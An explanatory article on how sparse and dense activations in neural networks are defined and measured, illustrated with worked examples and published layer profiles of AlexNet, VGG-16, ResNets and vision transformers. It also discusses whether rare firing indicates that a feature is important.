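# Sparse and dense activations in neural networks, and whether sparsity shows which features matter

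## What does it mean for a feature to fire sparsely or densely?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into successive layers of numbers before it gives an answer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and in many networks a large share of them are exactly zero. Some parts of a network produce a non-zero output, or fire, for only a handful of photographs, while others fire for nearly every one. Researchers call rare firing sparse and frequent firing dense.

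The vocabulary of sparse and dense firing comes from neuroscience. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) cited estimates that 1 to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at the same time, and argued that artificial networks would benefit from similar sparsity. Engineers are interested in sparse activations because a computer can skip any multiplication by zero. Sparsity also interests researchers who study what goes on inside networks, because a feature that fires on few inputs seems to represent something specific.

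### From an image to a unit's response

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes convolutional layers as the backbone of most computer vision systems. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each of a filter's weights by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called the filter's feature map.

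A 2×2 filter whose rows are both −1, 1 fits in four positions on a 3×3 image whose rows are all 1, 0, 1 (bright, dark, bright). In the two left positions, the products of the filter and image values add up to −1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, and in the two right positions they add up to 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. So this filter gives a positive number where dark turns to bright from left to right, and a negative one where bright turns to dark.

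Most convolutional networks then pass each sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x). This leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets all others to zero. The feature map in the example now holds two 2s and two 0s.

A real layer has many filters. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network whose success established this approach to image recognition, has 256, each producing a 6×6 feature map. The output channel of one filter is called a unit. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) reduces each unit's output to a single response per image by keeping only the largest of its 36 values, which lowers performance slightly. By this convention, a unit fires on an image if its largest value is above zero. The example filter fires on its image although half of its map is zero, so how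 sparse a unit appears depends on whether one counts images or positions. The common measure APoZ (average percentage of zeros) counts positions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge, fur or a wheel. A single unit or a combination of many units may represent a feature.

Glorot and colleagues noted that about half of a ReLU network's hidden outputs are zero right after random initialisation. Training then changes this fraction. In *BitSparse* (2026), a small language model with a squared version of ReLU started at about 50% zeros and rose quickly to 82%, and a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters had about 93%. Some units end up dead, meaning their sums are negative for every input, so they always output zero.

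Not every network has exact zeros. Many language models use a smoother function, GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an input of −1 it gives about −0.16, and for −3 about −0.004. Because these values are small but not zero, somebody has to pick a cut-off for what counts as "firing". The cut-off can vary within a single paper. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses 0.0001 for one task and 0.0000001 for another.

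### Two ways to count

Suppose ten images pass through a layer of four units. The table shows an invented activation for each unit on each image.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Lifetime density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
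| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Population density | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | |

A unit's lifetime density is the share of images on which it fires, and an image's population density is the share of units that fire on it. Both average 40% here. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that the two averages are equal when units are simply on or off, because each is the total number of firings (here 16) divided by the number of units times the number of images (here 40). The averages can differ with measures that take the strength of the response into account.

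The shared 40% average hides how firing is distributed across units and images. None of the four units fires on 40% of the images. One is dead, and another fires on every image. A layer in which all four units fire on the same four images and are silent on the other six would also average 40%, with a population density of 100% on those four images and 0% on the rest.

*Supervised Training of Siamese Spiking Neural Networks with Earth Mover's Distance* (2022) trained a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, and found that only about 15% of them took part in processing any one image. A different subset responded each time, and hardly any neuron was silent on every image, so deleting idle neurons would barely have shrunk the network. The 15% figure alone doesn't show this, because it would also fit a network with 15% of its neurons always on and the rest dead.

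Neither count determines the other, so a method meant to produce both kinds of sparsity must enforce each one. The method in *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) trains toward an ideal output in which exactly one entry is active per training example. It separately constrains each entry's activity over the whole dataset, which rules out dead outputs.

Low density also doesn't imply high information. Foldiak and Endres observe that swapping "on" and "off" turns any code of on/off units with more than half active into one with fewer than half active, without losing information. A unit that fired on nine images but not on image 3 would identify image 3 as well as unit A does.

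### Zeros in the weights are a different matter

According to *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), people who call a network sparse without saying more usually mean its weights. Weight sparsity is the share of connections that are zero, and it can change independently of activation sparsity, as the small filter from before shows. Setting the filter's bottom row to zero removes half of its weights and shrinks its sums to −1 and 1, but after ReLU the zeros are in the same places as before. If we instead keep the original weights and subtract 3 from every sum, as a learned constant called a bias might do, every activation becomes zero even though none of the weights are.

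Weights are fixed once training ends, so an engineer can locate their zeros in advance, whereas the zeros among the activations change with each input. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) works out how much computation could be saved by combining sparse weights with sparse activations. If 90% of the weights and 90% of the activations are zero, only about one product in a hundred is non-zero.

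Weight sparsity and activation sparsity influence each other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with about 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero, and separately limited activations to 1 in 4 non-zero. They found that sparser weights led to sparser activations in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, even though they had not directly constrained activations there.

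### Firing rate, selectivity and importance

A unit can fire rarely without being specific to anything, and it can be specific to something without the network relying on it. Discussions of sparse features often infer specificity from rare firing, and then reliance from specificity. The table can be used to build a counterexample to each inference. Suppose images 1 to 5 show cats and images 6 to 10 show dogs.

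Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. The index in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) takes the unit's highest mean response to any class, subtracts its mean response to the other classes, and divides by the sum of the two. It runs from 0 (equal mean responses to all classes) to 1 (no response to any other class). Unit A averages 0.2 on cats and 0 on dogs, so it scores 1. Unit C averages 3 and 1, so it scores 0.5. Unit B scores 0.2, and the index is undefined for the dead unit D.

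Of the three live units, unit A fires least often and is the most selective, but it is a poor cat detector because it misses four cats out of five. Unit C fires on every image, yet a cut-off at 2 sorts all ten correctly. Failures like unit A's are common in practice. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), the most selective units in AlexNet missed many members of their class, fired on many images outside it, or both. The index also gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, a weakness acknowledged in the 2018 paper that defined it.

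A unit's importance depends on how much the output changes when the unit is removed. To measure this, researchers use ablation, silencing a unit and recording how much performance drops. If a classifier answers "cat" whenever unit C exceeds 2, silencing C makes it answer "dog" ten times, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Silencing A, B or D doesn't change its answers.

Ablation can also mislead when units are redundant. Suppose the layer has an exact copy of unit C, and the classifier answers "cat" when the two add up to more than 2.5. The sums are 6 for cats and 2 for dogs. With either copy silenced they are 3 and 1, and every answer is still right. Single removals would therefore suggest that neither copy matters, but silencing both lowers accuracy to 50%. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one readable unit from a language model changed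 its next-word predictions by a negligible amount, and gives redundancy as the reason. It proposes removing the feature's whole direction, across all the units that carry it.

How important a unit appears also depends on which output is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that highly selective units can be crucial for recognising one class but barely affect overall accuracy.

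Some experiments hold firing rate constant to test whether other factors affect a feature's importance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies language models whose activations a sparse autoencoder has re-expressed as a few active entries from a large dictionary. The researchers removed entries that seemed to support a task and, as a control, removed random sets of the same size whose members fired about as often and as strongly. Removing the chosen entries hurt performance more, so frequency and strength of firing alone could not explain their importance.

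### Important for which task?

Unit B could be useful for a different task, even though it has looked useless so far. Suppose images 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are the only ones that show an indoor scene. Unit B then detects indoor scenes perfectly, so anyone who reuses this layer to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor will want unit B and won't need unit C. Sorting photographs this way is a downstream task, which is a task for which people reuse a network's features after training.

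A trained network can be reused in several ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Because the probe is so simple, its success is evidence that the activations already contained the information it needed in an accessible form. Fixed-feature transfer also keeps the network frozen and trains only a new final stage for the new task. Fine-tuning continues training on the new data, so the network's own weights change too.

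Agrawal and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of AlexNet. Accuracy at classifying photographs into 397 kinds of scene was 48.4% with frozen features and 52.2% after fine-tuning. On an object-detection task, mean average precision rose from 45.5 to 54.1 out of 100. It is easier to tell which features matter when they are frozen, because fine-tuning can repair or replace a poor feature.

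In the same paper, replacing every activation above zero with 1 and all others with 0 barely hurt performance, so the pattern of which units fire on which images held most of the information those tasks needed. This seems to favour counting firings, but a unit's lifetime density is only the fraction of images it fires on and leaves out which ones. Unit B's density would still be 50% if it fired on images 1 to 5 instead, but it would then be a perfect cat detector.

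### Sparse along which axes?

So far each unit has had its own column of numbers, but units are only one way to describe a layer. A layer's response to an image is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and we can describe the same point along other axes.

Suppose two units respond to one image with (1, 0) and to another with (0, 1). Half of these values are zero, so activation sparsity is 50%. A linear classifier can tell the images apart by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 and −1. Rotating both points by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which contain no zeros. The points are as far apart as before, and a linear classifier separates them just as well by multiplying the first number by 1.41 and ignoring the second, which again gives 1 and −1. Foldiak and Endres state the general rule that any invertible linear transformation of a code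 preserves whatever a linear function could read from it, though it may change the sparseness a great deal.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer before and after a random rotation. They looked for units whose strongest responses overlapped with image regions that people had labelled with a concept such as "lamp" or "wheel", and counted the distinct concepts. The count was 80% lower after the rotation. The rotated layer could still discriminate as well as before, because the next stage of the network can begin by undoing the rotation. The readability of a layer's units is therefore a separate property from what the layer can do, and so is their sparsity.

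The original axes are still not arbitrary, because ReLU acts on one unit at a time. Applied after the 45-degree rotation, it would turn −0.71 into 0 and change the points themselves. An experiment in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) suggests that the activation function makes the units special. In two networks, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units at layers with no activation function, though these layers had far fewer of them to begin with.

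It is also not settled which axes are best. The usual argument for looking beyond single units is that the concepts a network uses need not line up with them. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

How often a feature fires depends on the choice of axes, the cut-off and the set of inputs. Its importance depends on the task and on how the feature is removed. These definitions don't imply that frequency and importance are related, but they might be related in real networks, because training could happen to favour features that are both rare and useful. Whether firing frequency shows that a task needs a feature therefore has to be tested.

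## How is activation sparsity measured in a convolutional network?

To test whether rarely firing features matter, researchers first need to measure how rarely each feature fires. They can do this in several ways, and the results for the same network can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The sparsity measures all summarise the same data. When N images pass through a layer with C filters, each with a feature map H positions high and W positions wide, the layer produces N × C × H × W activations. For 50,000 images and the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, each with 36 values per image, that is about 461 million activations. A measure reduces them to one number per filter, per image or per layer.

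### Counting zeros

The simplest measure is the share of activations that are exactly zero. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, write it for a whole layer as

zeros in the layer / (N × C × H × W)

and for a single channel (a unit) as

zeros in the channel / (N × H × W).

The per-channel version is identical to the average percentage of zeros (APoZ). Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) introduced APoZ in *Network Trimming* to find units that they could delete. They computed it on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. In VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, 631 units had an APoZ above 90%.

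Authors disagree on whether sparsity means the share of zeros or the share of non-zeros. Agrawal and colleagues use it for the share of non-zeros, as do Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, so a lower sparsity in their tables means more zeros.

Counting zeros doesn't measure how strong a response is, so an activation of 0.001 counts the same as one of 50. APoZ also doesn't show how a unit's activations are spread across images. A unit with a 14×14 map that fires at exactly one of the 196 positions on every image has an APoZ of 99.5%. A unit that fires at all 196 positions on one image in 196, and nowhere on the rest, has the same APoZ. The first unit might respond to the brightest spot in any photograph, while the second might respond to a texture that fills the frame in a few photographs.

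### Measures that use the strength of the response

Neuroscientists rarely meet exact zeros, because real neurons fire now and then without any stimulus. The measure named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls avoids the problem. For a unit with responses r to a set of images, it is

(mean r)² / mean(r²).

Suppose a unit responds to 10 of 100 images with strength 1 and to the other 90 not at all. Its mean response is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. The squared responses are also ten 1s and ninety 0s, so their mean is 0.1, and the measure is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. If the unit responded with strength 7 instead, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be 49 times larger, and the result would still be 0.1. The measure therefore equals lifetime density for a unit that responds either with one fixed strength or not at all.

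It departs from the count when strengths vary. Unit C in the earlier table of four units and ten images fires on every image, with strength 3 on five of them and 1 on the others. Its mean is 2 and its mean square is 5, so it scores 4/5 = 0.8 and not 1. One can also apply the formula to the four units' responses to a single image, which gives a population measure. Counting firings gave an average of 40% either way. With the Treves-Rolls measure the average is 0.35 over units and 0.37 over images, if the dead unit counts as 0. (Strictly, its score is 0/0.)

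Hoyer's measure, from 2004, runs in the opposite direction: 1 is the sparsest value and 0 the densest. It compares two ways of adding up n responses. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The measure is

(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

For the unit that fires equally on 10 of 100 images, L1 is 10 and L2 is √10, or about 3.16. Their ratio is also 3.16, so Hoyer's measure is (10 − 3.16) / 9 = 0.76. For non-negative responses, Hoyer's measure contains the same information as the Treves-Rolls measure, because L1/L2 = √(n × Treves-Rolls value), where n is the number of images.

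The score differs from the percentage of inactive responses. A unit that fires equally on half of 100 images scores 0.33. The score also depends on the number of responses, n. If exactly a tenth of the responses are active and equal, the score is 1 for 10 responses, 0.76 for 100 and 0.71 for 1,000. Comparing a layer with 64 channels to one with 2,048 therefore mixes the effect of sparsity with the effect of width.

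Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied Hoyer's measure to ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 50,000 ImageNet images. They first added up each channel's values over all positions, so their score describes how unevenly one image's response is spread over the channels. They scored both the activations and what they call contributions, which are estimates of how far each channel pushed the network's top prediction up or down. The contributions were sparser than the activations at every layer, and the contributions became sparser with depth. ResNet-50 also gets wider with depth, but width cannot explain the rise in sparsity, because widening a layer at constant density lowers Hoyer's score.

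A channel can be active on an image but contribute little to the network's answer. Contributions can also be negative. Hoyer's measure handles this by taking absolute values, but in the Treves-Rolls formula, positive and negative values would cancel in the mean.

### A measure taken before the ReLU

Huesmann and colleagues, in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, work with the filters' sums before the ReLU. At each position of the map they take the list of sums a from all D filters. A softmax function turns the list into positive numbers p that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each sum and dividing by the total. Next comes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is large when the numbers are similar and small when one of them dominates. The perplexity, e^H, then runs from 1 to D, and one can think of it as the effective number of filters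 that share the response. The sparsity at that position is

1 − e^H / D.

Suppose the sums for four filters are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The softmax converts them to 0.87 and three values of 0.043. The entropy is 0.53 and the perplexity is 1.70, so the sparsity is 1 − 1.70/4 = 0.58. Four equal sums would score 0, and the score approaches its maximum of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 when one sum is far above the rest.

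This calculation doesn't use zero as a threshold, so it works with any activation function, but the score and the number of filters that fire can change independently. Adding 10 to every sum gives 12, 9, 9 and 9. The score is still 0.58 because softmax depends only on the differences between the sums, but after ReLU all four filters fire instead of one. Dividing the original sums by 10 gives 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The same single filter fires, but the score drops to 0.01. When the score rises during training, which Huesmann and colleagues link to overfitting, the cause could be larger sums as well as fewer active filters.

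The next table applies the four kinds of measure to sets of 100 responses. Each set can represent one unit's responses to 100 images or 100 units' responses at one position. The second interpretation suits the perplexity measure. Low values mean sparse responses in the two middle columns, and high values mean sparse responses in the last two.

| 100 responses | Share of non-zeros | Treves-Rolls | Hoyer | Perplexity-based |
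|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1, ninety of 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Ten of 10, ninety of 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Ten of 1, ninety of 0.01 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| All 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ninety-nine of 1, one of 100 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Replacing the zeros with a faint response of 0.01 raises the share of non-zeros from 10% to 100% but barely changes the other measures. In the last row, the unit responds to every image, but one response is so large that the set scores as sparser on all three strength-based measures than a set with ten firings in a hundred. The share of non-zeros is the right measure for an engineer who hopes to skip multiplications by zero, since none of these hundred can be skipped, while the strength-based measures are better for finding a feature that stands out on one image.

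### Positions, images and pooling

Any measure of sparsity depends on where in the network it is applied and what counts as one response. Pooling, which condenses a feature map into fewer values, affects the result most. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each map into a single number per image, and a linear probe usually works on these averages.

Suppose a unit has a 7×7 map and each of its 49 positions fires on 5% of images, independently of the others. All 49 are silent on 0.95⁴⁹ = 8.1% of images, so the map's average is non-zero on the other 91.9%. The unit's density is therefore 5% when one counts positions and 92% when one counts pooled values. Taking the map's maximum instead of its average, as Agrawal and colleagues did, also gives 92%, because after ReLU both are above zero whenever at least one position fires. The density per position would have to be about 1.4% for the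 pooled density to be 50%.

In a real network, neighbouring positions tend to fire together rather than independently, because they cover overlapping parts of the image. Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) observed in *Compressing DMA Engine* that the zeros in activation maps form clusters. If each position has a density of 5%, the pooled density can be anywhere from 5%, when all 49 positions always fire together, to 100%, when the firings are spread as evenly as possible, with two or three on each image.

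The effect can be large in practice. In ResNet-50, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* that the share of non-zero values fell with depth and was lowest at the last convolutional layer. After average pooling, 92.8% of the values were non-zero in networks trained with the standard objective, although some other objectives brought this below 25%. The mechanism is the same as in the example, though the closeness to its 92% is a coincidence.

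Averaging also produces weak values. If only one position out of 49 responds, with strength 1, the average is about 0.02, which counts as firing just as an average of 1 does. A unit that is non-zero for nine images in ten after pooling may be strongly active for only a few. The Treves-Rolls measure would reflect this, unlike the share of non-zeros.

### Residual additions

ResNets complicate the measurement further because each block adds its result to its own input before applying its last ReLU. Suppose the input to a block is 2, 0, 1 and 0, and the block computes −1, 1, 1 and −1. Two of the four input values are non-zero, and a ReLU applied to the block's result alone would also leave two non-zero values. But the sum is 1, 1, 2 and −1, so three values are non-zero after the final ReLU. The addition can carry an activation forward from an earlier layer even when the block adds nothing to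 it.

Kornblith and colleagues counted non-zero activations after each residual block's addition and the ReLU that follows it. Counting at the ReLUs inside each block measures different activations, so the two sparsity profiles are not interchangeable.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. They do not apply ReLU after the addition, so their residual stream has practically no exact zeros. Researchers instead count zeros inside the MLP blocks, small fully connected networks between the attention steps. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) counts zeros only at the outputs of activation functions and leaves out components without one, such as attention. A transformer with 95% zeros by this count still has many other values that are almost never zero.

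### Activation functions without exact zeros

With ReLU, counting negative sums before the function gives the same share as counting zeros after it. With GELU, the two counts differ. Shvetsov and colleagues trained MaxViT-Tiny, an image network that combines convolution and attention, with its usual GELU. 70.5% of the sums entering the activation functions were negative, but only 1.5% of the outputs counted as zero. They then replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data. This raised the share of zero outputs to 74.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.30% to 70.15%. Most of the GELU network's outputs were already small, but counting zeros missed nearly all of them.

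*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with GELU or the similar SiLU have no strictly zero activations. The cut-off for counting an activation as zero can therefore determine the measured sparsity. Suppose the sums entering a GELU follow a standard normal distribution, for which ReLU would give 50% zeros. If outputs between −0.01 and 0.01 count as zero, the share of zeros is 2%. With a cut-off of 0.1 it is 23%, and with 0.2 it is 63%. The last jump is large because GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a cut-off of 0.2 counts the outputs for all negative sums as zero, along with those for some weakly positive ones.

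Peng and colleagues propose instead counting the inputs at which the slope of the activation function is not zero, a measure they call derivative sparsity. For ReLU the slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the new count equals the old one. A ReLU shifted up by 1 would output 1 for every negative sum and so have no zeros, but its slope there would still be zero. Peng and colleagues found that for some functions of this sort, derivative sparsity persists when activation sparsity disappears. GELU still needs a cut-off, because its slope is small for very negative sums but not exactly zero.

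Even with ReLU, counting only exact zeros as inactive is a choice. Potgieter and colleagues made it deliberately, and noted that very small activations could also be treated as inactive and that other cut-offs would be worth testing.

### Which images, and how to average over layers

Measured density is also an estimate from a sample of images. Rhu and colleagues used 50 images, Potgieter and colleagues 5,000, and Hu and colleagues 50,000. Fifty images are enough to estimate the average over a layer with hundreds of thousands of activations per image, but far too few for a single unit that rarely fires. A unit that fires on one image in a thousand has a 95% chance of not firing on any of the 50, and would then look dead. Among 50,000 images, it would fire on about 50.

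Measured sparsity can differ between training and test images. Peng and colleagues trained a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B, with ReLU on ImageNet and found 10.4% non-zero activations on the training set but 8.7% on the test set. In a larger vision transformer, Swin-B, the figures were 5.6% and 5.7%.

A single sparsity figure for a whole network depends on how its layers are weighted. Rhu and colleagues reported 49.4% zeros for AlexNet, weighting each layer by its number of activations. AlexNet's first convolutional layer produces 96 maps of 55×55, or 290,400 values per image, while its large fully connected layers produce 4,096 each, so the weighted figure mostly reflects the early layers, which are the densest. A plain average of the seven AlexNet layers that Agrawal and colleagues measured gives 63% zeros, even though they measured some layers after pooling, which usually lowers the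 share of zeros.

### Layer-by-layer profiles of older networks

The best-known profiles come from networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Agrawal and colleagues reported the following shares of non-zero activations for AlexNet, where conv-1 to conv-5 are convolutional layers and fc-6 and fc-7 are fully connected.

| conv-1 | conv-2 | conv-3 | conv-4 | conv-5 | fc-6 | fc-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
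| 87.5% | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 21.6% |

Max pooling accounts for much of the first figure in the fall from 87.5% to 16.1%. Agrawal and colleagues measured conv-1, conv-2 and conv-5 after max pooling and the other layers directly after ReLU. Rhu and colleagues measured AlexNet's first layer before pooling and found that its density stayed within two percentage points of 50% throughout training. AlexNet pools over 3×3 windows. If half of the positions were active before pooling, the pooled density would be 50% if all nine positions in a window always agreed and 99.8% if they were independent. Three independent positions would give 87.5%, which is plausible for neighbouring positions that partly agree. Without pooling, density would fall with depth from about 50%.

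Hu and colleagues measured the mean APoZ of every layer in VGG-16 directly after ReLU. The network has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling.

| Block | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 31.3% | – |
| 2 | 33.9% | 52.0% | – |
| 3 | 47.9% | 48.8% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 79.7% | 93.2% |

The two large fully connected layers that follow have means of 75.3% and 74.1%, so the last convolutional layer is the sparsest. Sparsity also rises unevenly. In each of blocks 2 to 5, the layer just before pooling has the most zeros, and the first layer of the next block has fewer.

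Pooling then makes the activations less sparse before they reach the next layer. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 6.8% of the activations are non-zero after ReLU. The network pools over 2×2 windows, so about 25% of the pooled values would be non-zero if the four positions in a window were independent. Counting non-zero values after ReLU therefore overestimates the sparsity of the input to the first fully connected layer.

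Rhu and colleagues suggested why activations tend to be sparser in later layers. Early layers respond to edges, corners and colours, which occur in images of every class. Later layers respond to features such as text or dogs' faces, which occur in only some classes, so they are inactive on most images. The researchers did not test this hypothesis, and firing rates alone can't confirm it.

The trend doesn't hold in every network either. Potgieter and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's sums over a batch of images to a mean and spread that the network learns. Sparsity dropped markedly in the last layers without batch normalisation but stayed fairly high throughout the network with it. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, batch normalisation instead made all but the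 last layer denser.

### Newer networks

Recent measurements cover residual networks and vision transformers. The table converts them all to the share of ReLU outputs that are non-zero. In every network except ResNet-18, the researchers had to replace the usual GELU with ReLU.

| Network | Non-zero after ReLU | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.4% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 20.2% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
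| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet | 8.7% | Peng and colleagues |
| Swin-B, trained on ImageNet | 5.7% | Peng and colleagues |
| ViT-L, trained on Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 3.9% | Peng and colleagues |

The transformers are far sparser inside their MLP blocks than AlexNet was in its convolutional layers. ResNet-18 is the exception, which Shvetsov and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation recentring the sums just before each ReLU. Recentring doesn't force half of the outputs to be zero, however, because the network also learns an offset for each channel and can move its sums back below zero. This may explain how batch normalisation could make VGG-16 sparser in experiments by Potgieter and colleagues.

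Changing the training data made little difference to ViT-B, whose share of non-zero activations was 8.7% after training on ImageNet and 9.2% after training on 40 million images from the web collection LAION. Peng and colleagues concluded that the density that arises without special effort depends mainly on a network's architecture and size. If so, we can infer little from a low average density about the features a network has learned from a particular dataset.

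Melander and colleagues also applied Hoyer's measure to ViT-B. Sparsity fell over the first blocks and rose again towards the end, whereas the sparsity of contributions in ResNet-50 had risen steadily with depth. In the MLP blocks, sparsity came close to its maximum shortly before the last layer and then dropped. As in ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations. The comparison between the two networks is loose, because a transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense and the researchers had to treat each hidden dimension as a channel.

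### How density changes during training

Measuring only a finished network also misses how its sparsity changed during training. Rhu and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations every 2,000 steps over 226,000 training steps, always on the same 50 images. In every layer but the first, the share of non-zeros dropped steeply at the start, while the network's error was falling fastest. It then rose, quickly at first and later slowly, and levelled off in the last phase. Five other convolutional networks followed a similar U-shaped pattern. Over all of training, an average of 62% of activations in the six networks were zero.

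Density and accuracy rose together in the second half of this curve, which counts against equating sparser with better. Rhu and colleagues believed that the network was extracting features it had previously neglected, and that the usual reductions of the learning rate (the size of each training step) also contributed. They attributed the early drop in density to the network learning which input features were unimportant for classification.

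Shvetsov and colleagues have since given a different explanation for the early drop. Before training, the weights are random, so any positive activation adds noise to the output that is unrelated to the right answer. Lowering that activation reduces the noise and therefore the average error. The first training steps therefore push weights in the negative direction, which makes more sums negative and more ReLU outputs zero. They proved that the average push is in this direction in a newly initialised ReLU network without normalisation, for two standard measures of error.

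They then trained a five-layer fully connected network on random inputs paired with random targets, so there was nothing to learn. The weights still drifted in the negative direction, except in the first layer, whose input has not passed through an activation function. This fits the AlexNet measurements, in which the first layer stayed near 50% sparsity while the others quickly became sparser. So at least part of the increase in sparsity early in training does not require useful features. The drift does not explain why the late layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 have the most zeros, because among the layers that drifted, the earlier ones drifted most.

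## Why would rare firing be a sign of useful signal?

Researchers have several reasons to expect sparse features to be useful. Firing uses energy in the brain, later stages of processing can often read a sparse code more easily, and theorists have built models of data in which the useful features are rare. But sparsity alone doesn't prove that features are useful, because a network's activations can become sparser early in training even when the data contain nothing to learn.

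### Economy of impulses in the brain

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed that the senses recode their messages to use as few nerve impulses as possible while losing little information. Neuroscientists now call this idea efficient coding. The code saves impulses by using the fewest for the most common inputs.

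Suppose two nerve fibres, A and B, fire together 60% of the time. A fires alone 20% of the time, neither fires 15%, and B fires alone 5%. Passing these patterns on unchanged takes 1.45 impulses on average. A relay with two output fibres could stay silent when A and B fire together, fire one output for A alone, fire the other when neither input fires, and fire both outputs for B alone. The average falls to 0.45 impulses, and the output still identifies the input exactly.

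In such a code, firing marks unusual events, which may or may not be important. Barlow compared the code to a morning paper, which doesn't report that the sun set the night before. If the animal in the example most needs to know when A and B fire together, it has to get that information from the absence of firing.

In 1972, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* turned the idea into a doctrine about the brain: the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Such a code needs many neurons in total, even though few are active at once.

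Suppose a set of photographs falls into 100 equally common classes. Identifying the class of one photograph takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of information. A perfect detector for one class fires on 1% of the photographs, and its output carries on average

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If there are 100 equally common classes, a unit that fires on every photograph from 50 of them and on none from the other 50 carries 1 bit of information about the class, the most an on/off unit can carry. Barlow noted that a nerve fibre's capacity peaks when it fires half of the time. Seven such units, each splitting the classes differently, can tell all 100 apart. Doing this with units that each fire on every photograph from one class and no others takes 99 units, since the last class can be identified when none of them fire.

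The detector carries more information per firing than the unit that fires half of the time. It carries 0.08 bits and fires on 1% of images, so it carries about 8 bits per firing, compared with 2 bits for the other unit. Together, the seven units fire 3.5 times per photograph on average, while the 99 detectors together fire at most once.

The detector is also easier to interpret. A single word, such as "zebra", can describe it, while a full description of the other unit is a list of 50 classes that may have nothing in common. Rare firing therefore makes a unit easy to name and reduces the computation it needs, even though the detector carries only about a twelfth as much information as the other unit.

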